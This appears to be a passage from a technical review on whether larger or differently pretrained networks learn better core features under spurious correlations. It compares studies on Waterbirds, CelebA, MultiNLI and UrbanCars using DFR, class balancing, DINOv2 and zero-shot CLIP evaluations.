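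A network can become more accurate by representing the bird better or by making better use of the background, but only the first improves its core features. This matters to anyone using accuracy to choose a network. In the simple model, with μ fixed at 1.5, moving k from 0.5 to its best value raises in-distribution accuracy by 0.8 points but lowers minority accuracy from 84% to 70%.

### What a separate effect of size would look like

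If size matters beyond its effect on accuracy, then larger networks should lie above or below the line for smaller ones. A regression could measure this:

    DFR worst-group accuracy = α + β · (in-distribution accuracy) + γ · log(parameters) + δ · (pretraining) + error

Here γ is the effect of size among networks with equal accuracy and the same pretraining. A value of zero would support the view that size affects core features only through accuracy. A positive value would mean that larger networks learn better core features than expected from their accuracy, and a negative value would mean they learn worse ones. Further terms could estimate the effect of architecture in the same way.

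No published study appears to have estimated γ, and the survey's fits limit its size only loosely. An r² that rounds to 1.0 is at least 0.95, so up to 5% of the variance could come from size, architecture, pretraining and chance together. If the DFR scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, the typical distance from the line could still be 1.8 points, and good networks often differ by no more than that.

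The MultiNLI results allow a crude estimate, because Izmailov and colleagues list the average accuracy of each model along with its DFR score. A least-squares line through the four models has a slope of about 1.4:

| Model | In-distribution accuracy | DFR worst-group accuracy | Value on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 82.3% | 73.8% | 73.6% |
| BERT-Large | 84.6% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 88.9% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
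| DeBERTa-Large | 90.2% | 84.8% | 84.4% |

All four models are within 0.4 points of the fitted line. After adjusting for in-distribution accuracy, BERT-Large did 0.4 points worse than the smaller BERT, and DeBERTa-Large did 0.7 points better than the smaller DeBERTa. These results show no sign of a separate effect of size or architecture. But a line with two free parameters will often fit four points well, and the scores have no error bars.

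Model size can clearly affect worst-group accuracy before DFR separately from its effect on in-distribution accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on CelebA with reweighting, the wider ones did better on average but much worse on the worst group. Ghosal and colleagues found a much milder case under ordinary training when they compared DeiT-Base with DeiT-Small on Waterbirds.

Estimating γ from existing surveys would be difficult even if we knew the size of every network. Size affects accuracy, so a small network that matches a large one must have some other advantage, such as better pretraining. If that advantage also improves core features in ways that accuracy doesn't capture, the comparison will make size look less useful than it is. The regression can correct for this only if it includes accurate information about pretraining, and a label such as "ImageNet-22k" leaves out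 many of the details.

The relationship also has to flatten near the top, where many of the largest networks are. At a slope of 3.9, the best Waterbirds network, which has a DFR score of 97.2%, would reach 100% after gaining 0.7 points of average accuracy. In a straight-line regression, this flattening could look like a harmful effect of size. The probit scale would reduce the problem, although Liang and colleagues' results suggest that some curvature might remain.

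A better test would pretrain several sizes of one architecture with the same data and method, varying the amount of pretraining so that each size covered a range of accuracies. Researchers could then plot DFR score against accuracy for each size. If the curves coincided, size would affect the DFR score only through accuracy. Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments come close to this design, but they measured overall accuracy on new photographs, not how well the networks had learned a core feature in the presence of a spurious one.

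## Whether widening a network and choosing a larger pretrained one are the same change

A ResNet-152 with random weights and one pretrained on ImageNet have the same number of parameters, but only the pretrained one has learned from about 1.3 million photographs. Studies of spurious correlation count both as large models, along with a linear classifier on 10,000 random features. Many of the conflicts over model size come from comparing models enlarged in these different ways, but some remain between studies that enlarged networks in the same way.

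### What "larger" can mean

Widening a randomly initialized network adds channels that have to learn everything from the target dataset, so on Waterbirds the wider network has more capacity but no more information about birds.

Adding random features to a frozen network, as Sagawa and colleagues did on Waterbirds, adds no learned features, and its effect changes as the number of features grows. A handful of random projections loses most of what the embedding contains, so the first additions give the classifier better access to information about the bird. In Sagawa and colleagues' simulation, models with very few projections did poorly for this reason, while a linear model that received the core feature directly could use it from the start. Once the classifier has enough projections to read the core feature, more of them mainly increase its capacity to memorize. This would explain why the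 lowest worst-group error on Waterbirds came at 90 projections rather than at one or 10,000.

Adding depth gives the network more steps in which to transform the image. The standard ResNets don't isolate this change, as the specifications listed by LaBonte and colleagues show:

| Network | Blocks in each stage | Length of embedding | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 512 | 11.2M |
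| ResNet-34 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 512 | 21.3M |
| ResNet-50 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 2,048 | 23.5M |
| ResNet-101 | 3, 4, 23, 3 | 2,048 | 42.5M |
| ResNet-152 | 3, 8, 36, 3 | 2,048 | 58.1M |

ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 have the same number of blocks, but ResNet-50's embedding is four times as long. ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 therefore differ in both depth and the amount of information that reaches the final layer.

A larger pretrained network may have learned better features from the pretraining images, but it also has more capacity to memorize the target dataset during fine-tuning. In Sagawa and colleagues' linear model, these two effects push the classifier in opposite directions. There is no reason to expect widening a network to have the same effect as choosing a larger pretrained one.

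### Width, depth and pretraining under ordinary training

*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, by Pham, Chan and colleagues, separates several of these changes. The researchers trained every network with ERM. They varied the depth of ResNet and of VGG, an older convolutional family without skip connections. They also varied the width of MobileNetV2, a network small enough for phones, and of ResNet-18, which ranged from a quarter of its usual number of channels to the full number. For text, they varied both the width and the depth of BERT. They trained the ResNet and BERT models both from pretrained weights and from random ones.

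The datasets were Waterbirds, MultiNLI and two tasks from CelebA. One CelebA task was the usual hair colour task. In the other, the label was whether a person wears lipstick and the spurious attribute was whether they wear earrings. The researchers trained until average training accuracy was at or close to 100%, and averaged the errors over the last ten epochs to reduce noise. To estimate uncertainty, they also reshuffled images between the training, validation and test splits, keeping the group proportions in each, and retrained.

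| Starting weights | Waterbirds | CelebA, both tasks | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Larger models did better | No clear effect | Larger models did better |
| Random | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Enlarging a network never clearly hurt. The biggest gain Pham and colleagues quote is on Waterbirds, where the worst-group error of a pretrained ResNet-152 was about 18 points lower than that of a pretrained ResNet-18.

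The architectures and the objective were the same in both rows, so the difference between them suggests that the gain came from what the larger networks had learned in pretraining. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because on Waterbirds the ResNets that varied in depth had a learning rate of 0.0005 when pretrained and 0.01 when they started from random weights. Some difference is sensible, since random weights need bigger changes, but a higher learning rate could also affect which features a network learns.

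The flat results from random weights are weaker evidence that size is harmless than they appear. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on Waterbirds, it misclassified 93% of its worst group. If Pham and colleagues' networks did about as badly, their error had little room to rise with size. Every network in their main series could also already fit nearly all the training data. In Sagawa and colleagues' simulation, worst-group error rose from 28.5% for the best small model to a plateau of about 55% for very large ones. Pham and colleagues' results would also look flat if their series began on such a plateau.

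Pham and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating Sagawa and colleagues' two experiments with ERM, starting from much smaller models. Worst-group error did not rise with model size in either experiment, and for large models it settled near 50% on both the CelebA hair colour task and Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues' own ERM runs had given similar results, with error above 50% on CelebA at every width and about 44% on Waterbirds. Both teams therefore found that widening a model trained with ERM past the interpolation threshold leaves its worst-group error about as high as before.

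Pham and colleagues advise using larger pretrained models when the groups are unknown, though this helps less than knowing the groups. They report a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 39.5% for ERM, against 84.6% for group DRO in an earlier study. That 45-point gap is more than twice the gain from replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-152.

### Scaling with balanced classes

Pham and colleagues did not correct for unequal class sizes in any of their experiments, and LaBonte and colleagues suspected that this had hidden some of the benefit of scale. Waterbirds has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, CelebA has 5.7 non-blond people for every blond person, and CivilComments has 7.9 non-toxic comments for every toxic one. MultiNLI's three classes are already equal in size.

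LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, from 3.4 to 88 million parameters, and five sizes of BERT, from 4.4 to 109 million. They didn't stop any run early, because they wanted to see the full effect of overfitting, and they trained on CelebA for about three times as many steps as usual.

With a suitable form of class balancing, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gains were up to 12 points among models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 points among models that didn't. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable form of it, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as the models grew, with the largest declines on CivilComments. Average accuracy on the training data rose with size in every case, so it did not reveal these declines.

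The 40-point figure probably overstates how much size helps models that can already do the task, and the 12-point figure is a better guide for them. The 40-point figure seems to come from MultiNLI, which none of the BERT models fitted perfectly. The smallest BERT has only two layers of 128 units, so much of the gain may come from larger models learning to compare sentences at all.

Worst-group accuracy kept improving well past the interpolation threshold on Waterbirds and CelebA, but declined slightly after it on CivilComments, even with suitable balancing. LaBonte and colleagues don't know why the datasets differ, but suggest that the image datasets may have a lower spurious-core information ratio. In Sagawa and colleagues' simulation, a lower ratio made increasing model size harmless or helpful. This explanation is still a guess, because the ratio can't be calculated for photographs or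 comments.

The model series that LaBonte and colleagues test could in principle separate the effects of width and depth. The architectures of the three smallest ConvNeXt-V2 networks differ only in width, and those of BERT-Small and BERT-Medium differ only in depth. But LaBonte and colleagues report each series as a single curve, and each step along it also changes the pretrained checkpoint.

### Why the balancing method matters

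Discarding examples, sampling the classes equally often and weighting the loss all give each class the same total influence on average, but they behave very differently in real training.

On CelebA and CivilComments, sampling the classes equally made worst-group accuracy collapse over a long run, until it was no better than without balancing. Weighting the loss had the same effect. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the rare group within the smaller class (blond men, on CelebA). Images of blond people make up 15% of CelebA's training set but half of each equally sampled batch. Over the equivalent of 20 passes through the data, the network trains on each of these images about 67 times and on each of the others about 12 times. The 1,387 images of blond men are few enough, and repeated often enough, for the network to memorize them. Stopping early at a well-chosen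 point seems to prevent most of the drop in accuracy.

The max-margin argument gives a second reason, because sampling some examples more often effectively weights them. A network trained with balanced sampling that fits every example should therefore move towards the solution it would have reached without balancing. In practice, it may remain far from that solution, since Hill and colleagues found that even a single retrained layer approaches the max-margin classifier extremely slowly. Overfitting to repeated images may therefore be the more important cause in runs of normal length.

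Discarding examples changes the training set itself, so its effect doesn't fade. Whether it helps depends on where the rare groups are. The group counts show what happens to them:

| Rare group | Full training set | After discarding examples from the larger class |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond men | 1,387 of 162,770 (0.9%) | 1,387 of 48,534 (2.9%) |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 56 of 4,795 (1.2%) | 56 of 2,226 (2.5%) |
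| Waterbirds, landbirds on water | 184 of 4,795 (3.8%) | about 56 of 2,226 (2.5%) |

CelebA's only rare group, blond men, is in the smaller class, so balancing the classes by discarding examples keeps every blond man and removes only non-blond people, who are plentiful. Waterbirds also has a rare group in its larger class, landbirds on water. Balancing this way removes about 70% of them, and worst-group accuracy falls.

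LaBonte and colleagues therefore combined discarding with equal sampling. They discarded enough of the larger class to reach a chosen ratio, then sampled the two classes equally from what remained. For the largest networks, a 2:1 ratio worked best on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%, slightly above the 79.9% from equal sampling alone. A 3:1 ratio worked best on CivilComments, with 77.6%. On CelebA, discarding alone was still best, with 74.1%.

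The benefit requires the right balancing method, but finding that method may not require group labels. LaBonte and colleagues tried choosing between methods by accuracy on the worst class, which needs only class labels. On each of the three datasets, they picked the same method as they did using worst-group accuracy.

A poor balancing method may mostly damage the final layer. Hill and colleagues found that retraining that layer on held-out data can recover the worst-group accuracy of an optimally class-balanced model, even if the original training wasn't optimally balanced. The features of unbalanced models could therefore be improving even where their accuracy curves are flat or falling. LaBonte and colleagues plot accuracy before any such retraining, so their results don't show whether this happens.

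Size can cause trouble in last-layer retraining as well, because bigger networks often have longer embeddings. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses a linear classifier with a weighted squared loss. Let δ be the overparameterization ratio, which compares the number of features with the number of examples, and let π be the smaller class's share of the data. Some choice of weights can make the two classes' error rates equal only if

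    δ ≤ 2π

Above this limit, the smaller class has the higher error no matter how heavily it is weighted. With a 10% minority class, the limit is only 0.2 features per example. Waterbirds' validation split has 1,199 images, of which 22% show waterbirds, so its limit is about 0.44. A ResNet-18 embedding has 0.43 features per example, just below the limit, and a ResNet-50 embedding has 1.71, well above it. The theory concerns classes, not groups, and simpler data than photographs, so these numbers only illustrate how a longer embedding could prevent weighting from balancing the errors. Where weighting can balance them, however, in the analysis it gives a much lower error than discarding data.

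### The ResNet series repeated with balanced classes

LaBonte and colleagues also reran Pham and colleagues' pretrained ResNets with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, balancing made the benefit of size much clearer, whether they fine-tuned the whole network or trained only the last layer. In the last-layer runs, the feature extractor was never trained on Waterbirds images, so the larger ResNets' advantage must come from their pretrained features, including the longer embeddings.

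This may also help explain why Mehta and colleagues' frozen ResNets peaked at ResNet-50 on the same dataset. Their linear classifier learned from the original training set, in which landbirds outnumber waterbirds.

On CelebA, balancing considerably raised the ResNets' worst-group accuracy, but larger ResNets still did no better than smaller ones. ConvNeXt-V2 did improve with size. The two families differ in design and perhaps in pretraining method, so it's unclear which difference explains why only ConvNeXt-V2 improved. These results do rule out class imbalance alone as the reason Pham and colleagues' CelebA results didn't improve with model size.

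### What Sagawa and colleagues tested

LaBonte and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Sagawa and colleagues, but they describe the earlier work incorrectly. They say that widening ResNet-18s lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA under class-imbalanced ERM. Sagawa and colleagues found this drop with group reweighting, which also balances the classes. They widened a ResNet-10 on CelebA, and on Waterbirds they used a ResNet-18 only as a frozen feature extractor.

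The mistake matters because balancing would be the obvious cure if the harm had appeared under imbalanced ERM. The harm actually appeared in models that were already corrected for imbalance by weighting examples. LaBonte and colleagues saw weighting and equal sampling fail in the same way after long training on CelebA. Both teams also found that larger models did better on CelebA when data was discarded to balance it, although Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups and LaBonte and colleagues balanced only the classes. The two studies therefore support each other more than LaBonte and colleagues' description suggests.

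### The studies side by side

The table below compares the designs of the main studies. "Worst-group error" and "base accuracy" are measured on the model as trained, and "DFR accuracy" is worst-group accuracy after DFR.

| Study | What varied | Pretrained? | Objective | Fits all training data? | Measure | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, CelebA | Width of ResNet-10 | No | Group reweighting | Larger models only | Worst-group error | Harmful |
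| Sagawa and colleagues, Waterbirds | Random features | Frozen extractor only | Group reweighting | Larger models only | Worst-group error | Harmful |
| Sagawa and colleagues, both datasets | The same two changes | As above | ERM | Larger models only | Worst-group error | Poor at every size |
| Sagawa and colleagues, both datasets | The same two changes | As above | Group subsampling | Larger models only | Worst-group error | Helpful |
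| Pham and colleagues | Width or depth | Yes | ERM | Yes, or nearly | Worst-group error | Helpful on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, flat on CelebA |
| Pham and colleagues | Width or depth | No | ERM | Yes, or nearly | Worst-group error | Flat |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Size of checkpoint | Yes | ERM, suitable class balancing | Larger models, but none on MultiNLI | Base accuracy | Mostly helpful |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Size of checkpoint | Yes | ERM, no or unsuitable balancing | Larger models | Base accuracy | Flat or harmful |
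| Ghosal and colleagues | Size of ViT and BiT | Yes | ERM | All but ViT-Tiny, with ImageNet-21k | Base accuracy | Helpful with ImageNet-21k, mixed with ImageNet-1k |
| Izmailov and colleagues | Architecture, size and pretraining together | Yes | ERM | Not controlled | DFR accuracy | Best models include very large ones |
| Maity and colleagues | Random features, in theory | No | ERM | Larger models only | Minority squared error | Helpful |

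The best-known apparent conflict is between Sagawa and colleagues, who found that size hurts, and Izmailov and colleagues, who found very large networks among the best. Their experiments differ in pretraining, objective and measure, so both results could be true. Where their designs match, Sagawa and colleagues and Pham and colleagues both found no harm from widening under ERM.

Maity and colleagues' result looks like an exception, since more random features helped the minority under ERM, probably because their inputs contain no spurious attribute. They describe this setting as the worst case for a large model, because a model that could tell the groups apart might learn a separate rule for each. That wouldn't help much on Waterbirds, where the background shows whether a bird is on land, but whether the image belongs to a minority group also depends on the bird. A model would have to recognize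 the bird before it could choose the right rule.

### The conflicts that remain

Pham and colleagues' results still conflict with those of LaBonte and colleagues for pretrained networks trained without class balancing. Both groups trained ImageNet-pretrained networks on Waterbirds with ERM until the networks fitted the data or nearly did. Pham and colleagues found a steady benefit from size, while LaBonte and colleagues found no benefit or a decline for ConvNeXt-V2.

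Training settings could account for this. Pham and colleagues trained pretrained networks on Waterbirds using stochastic gradient descent with learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.01. LaBonte and colleagues used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.00001. Each team kept the same settings for every size within a series, so size would look helpful if those settings suited the larger networks better, and harmful if they suited the smaller ones better. The choice of architecture could also be the cause, and neither team's experiments separate its effect from that of the settings.

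*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares ResNet-18, 34, 50 and 101 on seven datasets and finds that results were generally less sensitive to model size than to the other settings in the comparison. Larger networks tended to have slightly higher overall accuracy or AUC, but the worst-off group's score didn't improve consistently. The paper recommends fixing a moderate size and tuning the optimization instead. The disagreement between the two earlier teams also suggests that the benefit of size depends on the dataset and the settings.

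The effect of size can also depend on the pretraining data. In Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, larger networks did better after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, but not reliably after pretraining on ImageNet-1k.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares the influence of model size and training data across many models that learn from images and text. It uses UrbanCars, a set of car images with two spurious attributes, the background and another object in the scene. The rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both attributes agreed with the label, but only 0.16 when both contradicted it. The amount of training data remained correlated with accuracy in all the subgroups. These correlations come from existing models that also differ in other ways, but they suggest that extra parameters help most when the context agrees with the label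 and that extra data help more generally.

No published study appears to vary width, pretraining and objective together in a single experiment. The most important missing combination is group reweighting on pretrained networks of several widths. Sagawa and colleagues found that increasing model size hurt under reweighting, while Pham and colleagues found that it helped with pretrained networks, so the two effects would compete in this setting. By the minimum-norm argument, the result should depend on whether a wider checkpoint makes the core feature easier to read by enough to outweigh its extra capacity to memorize.

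The experiment would take little compute on a dataset as small as Waterbirds. Pham and colleagues already used pretrained versions of ResNet-18 at four widths. Training each width from pretrained and from random weights, with ERM, group reweighting and subsampling, would take 24 combinations, or 72 runs with three random seeds. Measuring DFR accuracy as well as base accuracy would show whether any harm was in the features or in the final layer.

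## Whether the gains continue in self-supervised and vision-language models

Most of the networks compared so far were pretrained on labelled images, but many image classifiers now start from networks trained without class labels. *Self-supervised* networks, such as DINO, learn from images alone. *Vision-language* networks, such as CLIP, learn to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. Larger self-supervised networks have done much better on biased tasks than smaller ones, at least up to about 300 million parameters. For vision-language networks, the effect of size depends heavily on the test.

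### Self-supervised transformers on cats and dogs

*A²* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) tested four sizes of DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer, on cat and dog photographs from MetaShift. Every cat in the training set was indoors and every dog was outdoors. The test set reversed this, so a classifier that used only the setting would get every test image wrong.

The researchers froze each network and trained a logistic regression on its embeddings of the full images, without group labels. They did the same on Waterbirds, where they also ran DFR on the validation split. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

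| DINOv2 model | Parameters | Cats and dogs | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21M | 56.0% | 72.7% | 90.4% |
| ViT-B | 86M | 68.2% | 84.0% | 94.0% |
| ViT-L | 300M | 79.2% | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| ViT-G | 1.1B | 76.8% | 92.8% | 96.4% |

On cats and dogs, accuracy rose by 23 points from ViT-S to ViT-L, then fell slightly. Accuracy also levelled off on a harder task with eight kinds of animal, where ViT-L and ViT-G both scored 75.9% on their worst class. The small drop on cats and dogs is weak evidence that further scaling hurts accuracy. Repeated runs gave identical scores only because fitting the regression involves no randomness, so they don't show how much the result depends on the particular test images.

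On Waterbirds, ViT-G led ViT-S by 20 points with ordinary training and by only 6 with DFR. The smallest network therefore had most of the information about the bird, and the larger ones mainly made that information easier to learn from training data in which the background also predicted the label. DINOv2's pretraining used no species labels, which removes one objection to the earlier Waterbirds results, although the pretraining data may have included many photographs of the same species.

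The networks were frozen, so the larger ones could not memorize the training images by changing their features. Their longer embeddings do give the logistic regression more parameters with which to memorize the images, but this didn't outweigh the benefit of their better features.

### Why DFR fails without minority examples

MetaShift has no balanced validation set, so Rammohan and colleagues ran DFR on the training images. They set aside 20% to choose the hyperparameters and balanced the groups in the rest. The training set contains only indoor cats and outdoor dogs, so balancing the groups makes cats and dogs equally common, but the indoor or outdoor location still predicts the label perfectly.

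DFR scored 54.5%, 65.9%, 70.4% and 74.2% from ViT-S to ViT-G, below ordinary logistic regression at every size. Most of these gaps are within the variation between runs, but with ViT-L, DFR scored almost 9 points lower. These scores don't measure core features, because the data used to train the new last layer contain the same shortcut as the original training data. If those data included some outdoor cats and indoor dogs, DFR might do much better on the same embeddings.

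### Smaller models and attention to the object

Rammohan and colleagues also report that smaller self-supervised transformers are better at locating the main object. They measured how much of the class token's attention in the last layer fell inside a box drawn around the object:

    attention on the object = attention to patches inside the box / attention to all patches

On Waterbirds, this share fell from 82% for DINOv2's ViT-S to 61% for its ViT-G. The smallest model also had the highest share in each of the four other self-supervised families tested. In DINOv3, the share fell from 77% at 21 million parameters to 58% at 6.7 billion. Among CLIP models, by contrast, the smallest had the lowest share.

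They used this finding to crop images before classification. Their method finds the 64-by-64-pixel square with the most attention in a 224-by-224 image, then a 32-by-32 square that doesn't overlap it. It enlarges both crops, embeds them and trains a logistic regression on the combined embeddings. One network can choose the crops while another embeds them. On cats and dogs, worst-group accuracy was:

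| Network that embeds the image | Full image | Crops chosen by the same network | Crops chosen by ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 56.0% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| ViT-B | 68.2% | 71.8% | 76.2% |
| ViT-L | 79.2% | 70.6% | 75.5% |
| ViT-G | 76.8% | 73.7% | 76.6% |

Cropping narrowed the gap between ViT-S and ViT-G from 21 points to 5, or to 8 when ViT-S chose all the crops. The gap narrowed partly because cropping made the large networks worse. The two crops cover only about 10% of the image, so they probably remove useful parts of the animal along with the background.

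In the last column, all four networks received the same crops, and ViT-B still beat ViT-S by 8 points, which suggests that it represents the animal better. Networks larger than ViT-B did almost no better. On Waterbirds, where the method used a single crop, the gains continued past ViT-B, with results rising from 80.4% for ViT-S to 94.4% for ViT-G.

The finding about attention applies mainly to the last layer. In ViT-G, attention to the object peaked at layer 32 of 40. After that, more of it went to *registers*, extra vectors that don't correspond to any part of the image. Using an earlier layer to choose crops raised ViT-G's score on cats and dogs from 73.7% to about 78%, slightly better than with crops from ViT-S. ViT-G can evidently locate the animal, even if its last attention map doesn't show this well.

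Cropping also fails when the core feature is only part of the main object. On CelebA, a logistic regression on ViT-S embeddings classified 31% of blond men correctly using full images and 23% using crops, because attention tended to fall on the face or body instead of the hair.

### What a zero-shot test measures

Studies of vision-language models often use *zero-shot* classification, which involves no training on the target dataset. The model embeds a phrase for each label, such as "a photo of a cat", and chooses the label whose phrase is closest to the image:

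    prediction(x) = label c with the highest cosine similarity between image(x) and text(c)

In zero-shot classification, the text embeddings serve as the last layer's weights. If captions about ducks usually accompany pictures of water, the model may associate the word "duck" with water. A zero-shot test can reveal this association, but not what the model would learn from a biased set of duck photographs. A low score can also mean that the model represents an unusual label such as "landbird" poorly.

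*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* shows how much the type of test matters. It applies several tests to the same two image encoders, one from CLIP and one from SigLIP 2, a similar model with a different training loss. Both are of size ViT-B/16. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was:

| Classifier | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| Linear, trained with a 95% correlation | 61.6% | 67.4% |
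| Linear, trained with a 100% correlation | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| DFR, with a 95% correlation | 91.3% | 92.2% |

The encoders were the same in every row, so the large differences come from the classifier on top. Training the classifier on biased images beat zero-shot classification when the data included some minority examples, but did much worse when it included none. Training can hurt accuracy even at a 95% correlation. A second task used images of men and women pasted onto stereotyped backgrounds, such as kitchens for women. CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 48.3% with zero-shot classification, but only 23.4% with a linear classifier trained at that correlation.

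Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence in *Invisible Shortcuts* that correlations in pretraining data cause shortcuts. They trained ResNet-50s with CLIP's objective on three sets of 6.4 million images. The sets differed in how strongly the caption's topic correlated with camera details such as manufacturer and exposure time. The stronger the correlation, the more traces of the camera interfered with recognizing the image's content.

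They also found that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to such traces than networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k, and that image compression correlated more strongly with the labels in the larger dataset. More pretraining can therefore both improve core features and add shortcuts.

### Model size on CelebA and UrbanCars

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* compares 194 public models, from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, using zero-shot classification. CelebA has one spurious attribute and UrbanCars has two, the background and another object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The table gives rank correlations across the models:

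| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Larger models tended to do better on CelebA but not on UrbanCars, where ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0% had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2%.

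These correlations don't isolate the effect of size, and some of the models are weak. Those trained on the smallest unfiltered dataset averaged only 3.8% on ImageNet. To isolate size, the researchers compared 26 pairs of models that differed in size but shared the same family, training data, image resolution and patch size. These were all the possible pairs within 11 sets of matched models. The larger model had higher ImageNet accuracy in 25 pairs, and the average difference across all 26 was +2.6 points. On CelebA, the larger model had lower worst-group accuracy in 16 pairs, and the average difference was −0.6 points. The positive correlation on CelebA may therefore come mostly from other advantages of large models, such as better data.

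On UrbanCars, the larger model scored 4.2 points lower on average, but it did better in 12 pairs and worse in 13. The average decline comes from the nine pairs that involve SigLIP or SigLIP 2, where the average change was about −15 points. The other 17 pairs averaged about +1.5. In all five SigLIP sets, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 48 points from the Base to the Large size. This is the clearest sign of harm from size in the study, but all five sets used the same training data, so it may not apply to other models.

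Larger models do not consistently do better elsewhere, and the effect of size can apparently depend on image resolution. In MetaCLIP 2, another version of CLIP, moving from ViT-H to the larger ViT-bigG raised accuracy from 46.1% to 52.0% with images 224 pixels wide, but lowered it from 76.8% to 31.2% with images 378 pixels wide.

The wording of the labels also affects these correlations. When the researchers used 80 standard phrasings instead of their own, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19. That is still weak, but with 194 models it is unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation between the amount of data and worst-group accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.49.

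The study puts more weight on data quality, and reports that curated data can improve worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by up to 25 points. This figure compares models trained on DFNDR-2B, which averaged 78.7%, with models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B, which averaged 54.1%. It probably overstates the effect of curation, since the two groups of models also differ in design. DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B allow a fairer comparison, because DataComp was filtered from the same source as CommonPool. Models trained on DataComp and models trained on CommonPool both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on CelebA the DataComp models averaged 81.1% and the CommonPool models 52.7%.

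### One shortcut and two

Adding a second spurious attribute to the simple model used earlier shows why size could help with one shortcut and hurt with two. Suppose μ is the strength of the core evidence, and k₁ and k₂ are the influences of the background and the other object:

    accuracy when one shortcut misleads and there is no other:  Φ(μ − k₁)
    accuracy when two shortcuts mislead:                        Φ(μ − k₁ − k₂)

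As an illustration, if a larger model raises μ from 1.5 to 1.8 and each k from 0.3 to 0.5, accuracy rises from 88% to 90% with one misleading shortcut. With two, it falls from 82% to 79%, because the shortcuts together increase by 0.4 and the core evidence by only 0.3.

The results within UrbanCars partly fit this explanation. Size had a much weaker correlation with accuracy when both attributes contradicted the label than when both agreed with it. But the correlation was 0.49 when only the background was misleading and 0.25 when only the accompanying object was. If only the number of misleading attributes mattered, these correlations should be similar. Larger models may therefore rely more on the accompanying object in particular.

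The background can still mislead a model. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports UrbanCars results for three CLIP models. They classified 68% to 75% of the images correctly when the object was mismatched, but only 33% to 36% when the background was, which is worse than guessing. Their average accuracies differed by less than two points, so changing the network did little to solve the problem.

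CelebA and UrbanCars also differ in much more than the number of shortcuts. CelebA contains photographs of faces, while UrbanCars contains cars and objects pasted onto scenes. A cleaner test would use the same cars and vary only the number of attributes that correlate with the label in the pretraining data.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Tests with unedited photographs are more favourable to large models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal, each on an easy and a hard background, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. They tested CLIP models of different sizes trained on the same dataset, LAION-2B, without further training:

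| CLIP model | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 points |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 points |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points |

The largest model's drop was about half the smallest model's. Filtering the data had a similar benefit. A ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B dropped by 9.4 points, less than the much larger ViT-bigG/14 trained on LAION-2B. *From What to How* (2025) also found that larger CLIP models were better at telling images of a class from images that contained only features associated with that class.

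The animal test is biased because Wang and colleagues chose backgrounds that had lowered one small CLIP model's accuracy. The drop may also have causes other than the background, such as the hard photographs showing the animals less clearly. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that for some large CLIP models, separating the animal from its background left the drop almost unchanged, at about 10 points for one model and 6 for another.

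### What carries over to fine-tuned classifiers

The DINOv2 results are the most relevant to classifiers trained on biased data because they include such training, although it updated only the last layer. They support the earlier finding that larger pretrained networks often have better core features. They don't show whether fine-tuning the whole network would preserve this advantage.

Zero-shot results predict performance after training less reliably, because training replaces the text embeddings with a new last layer. SigLIP's losses on UrbanCars might disappear, or new ones might arise. Running DFR on the Base and Large encoders would help show whether the losses come from the features or from how the model matches images to the label phrases.

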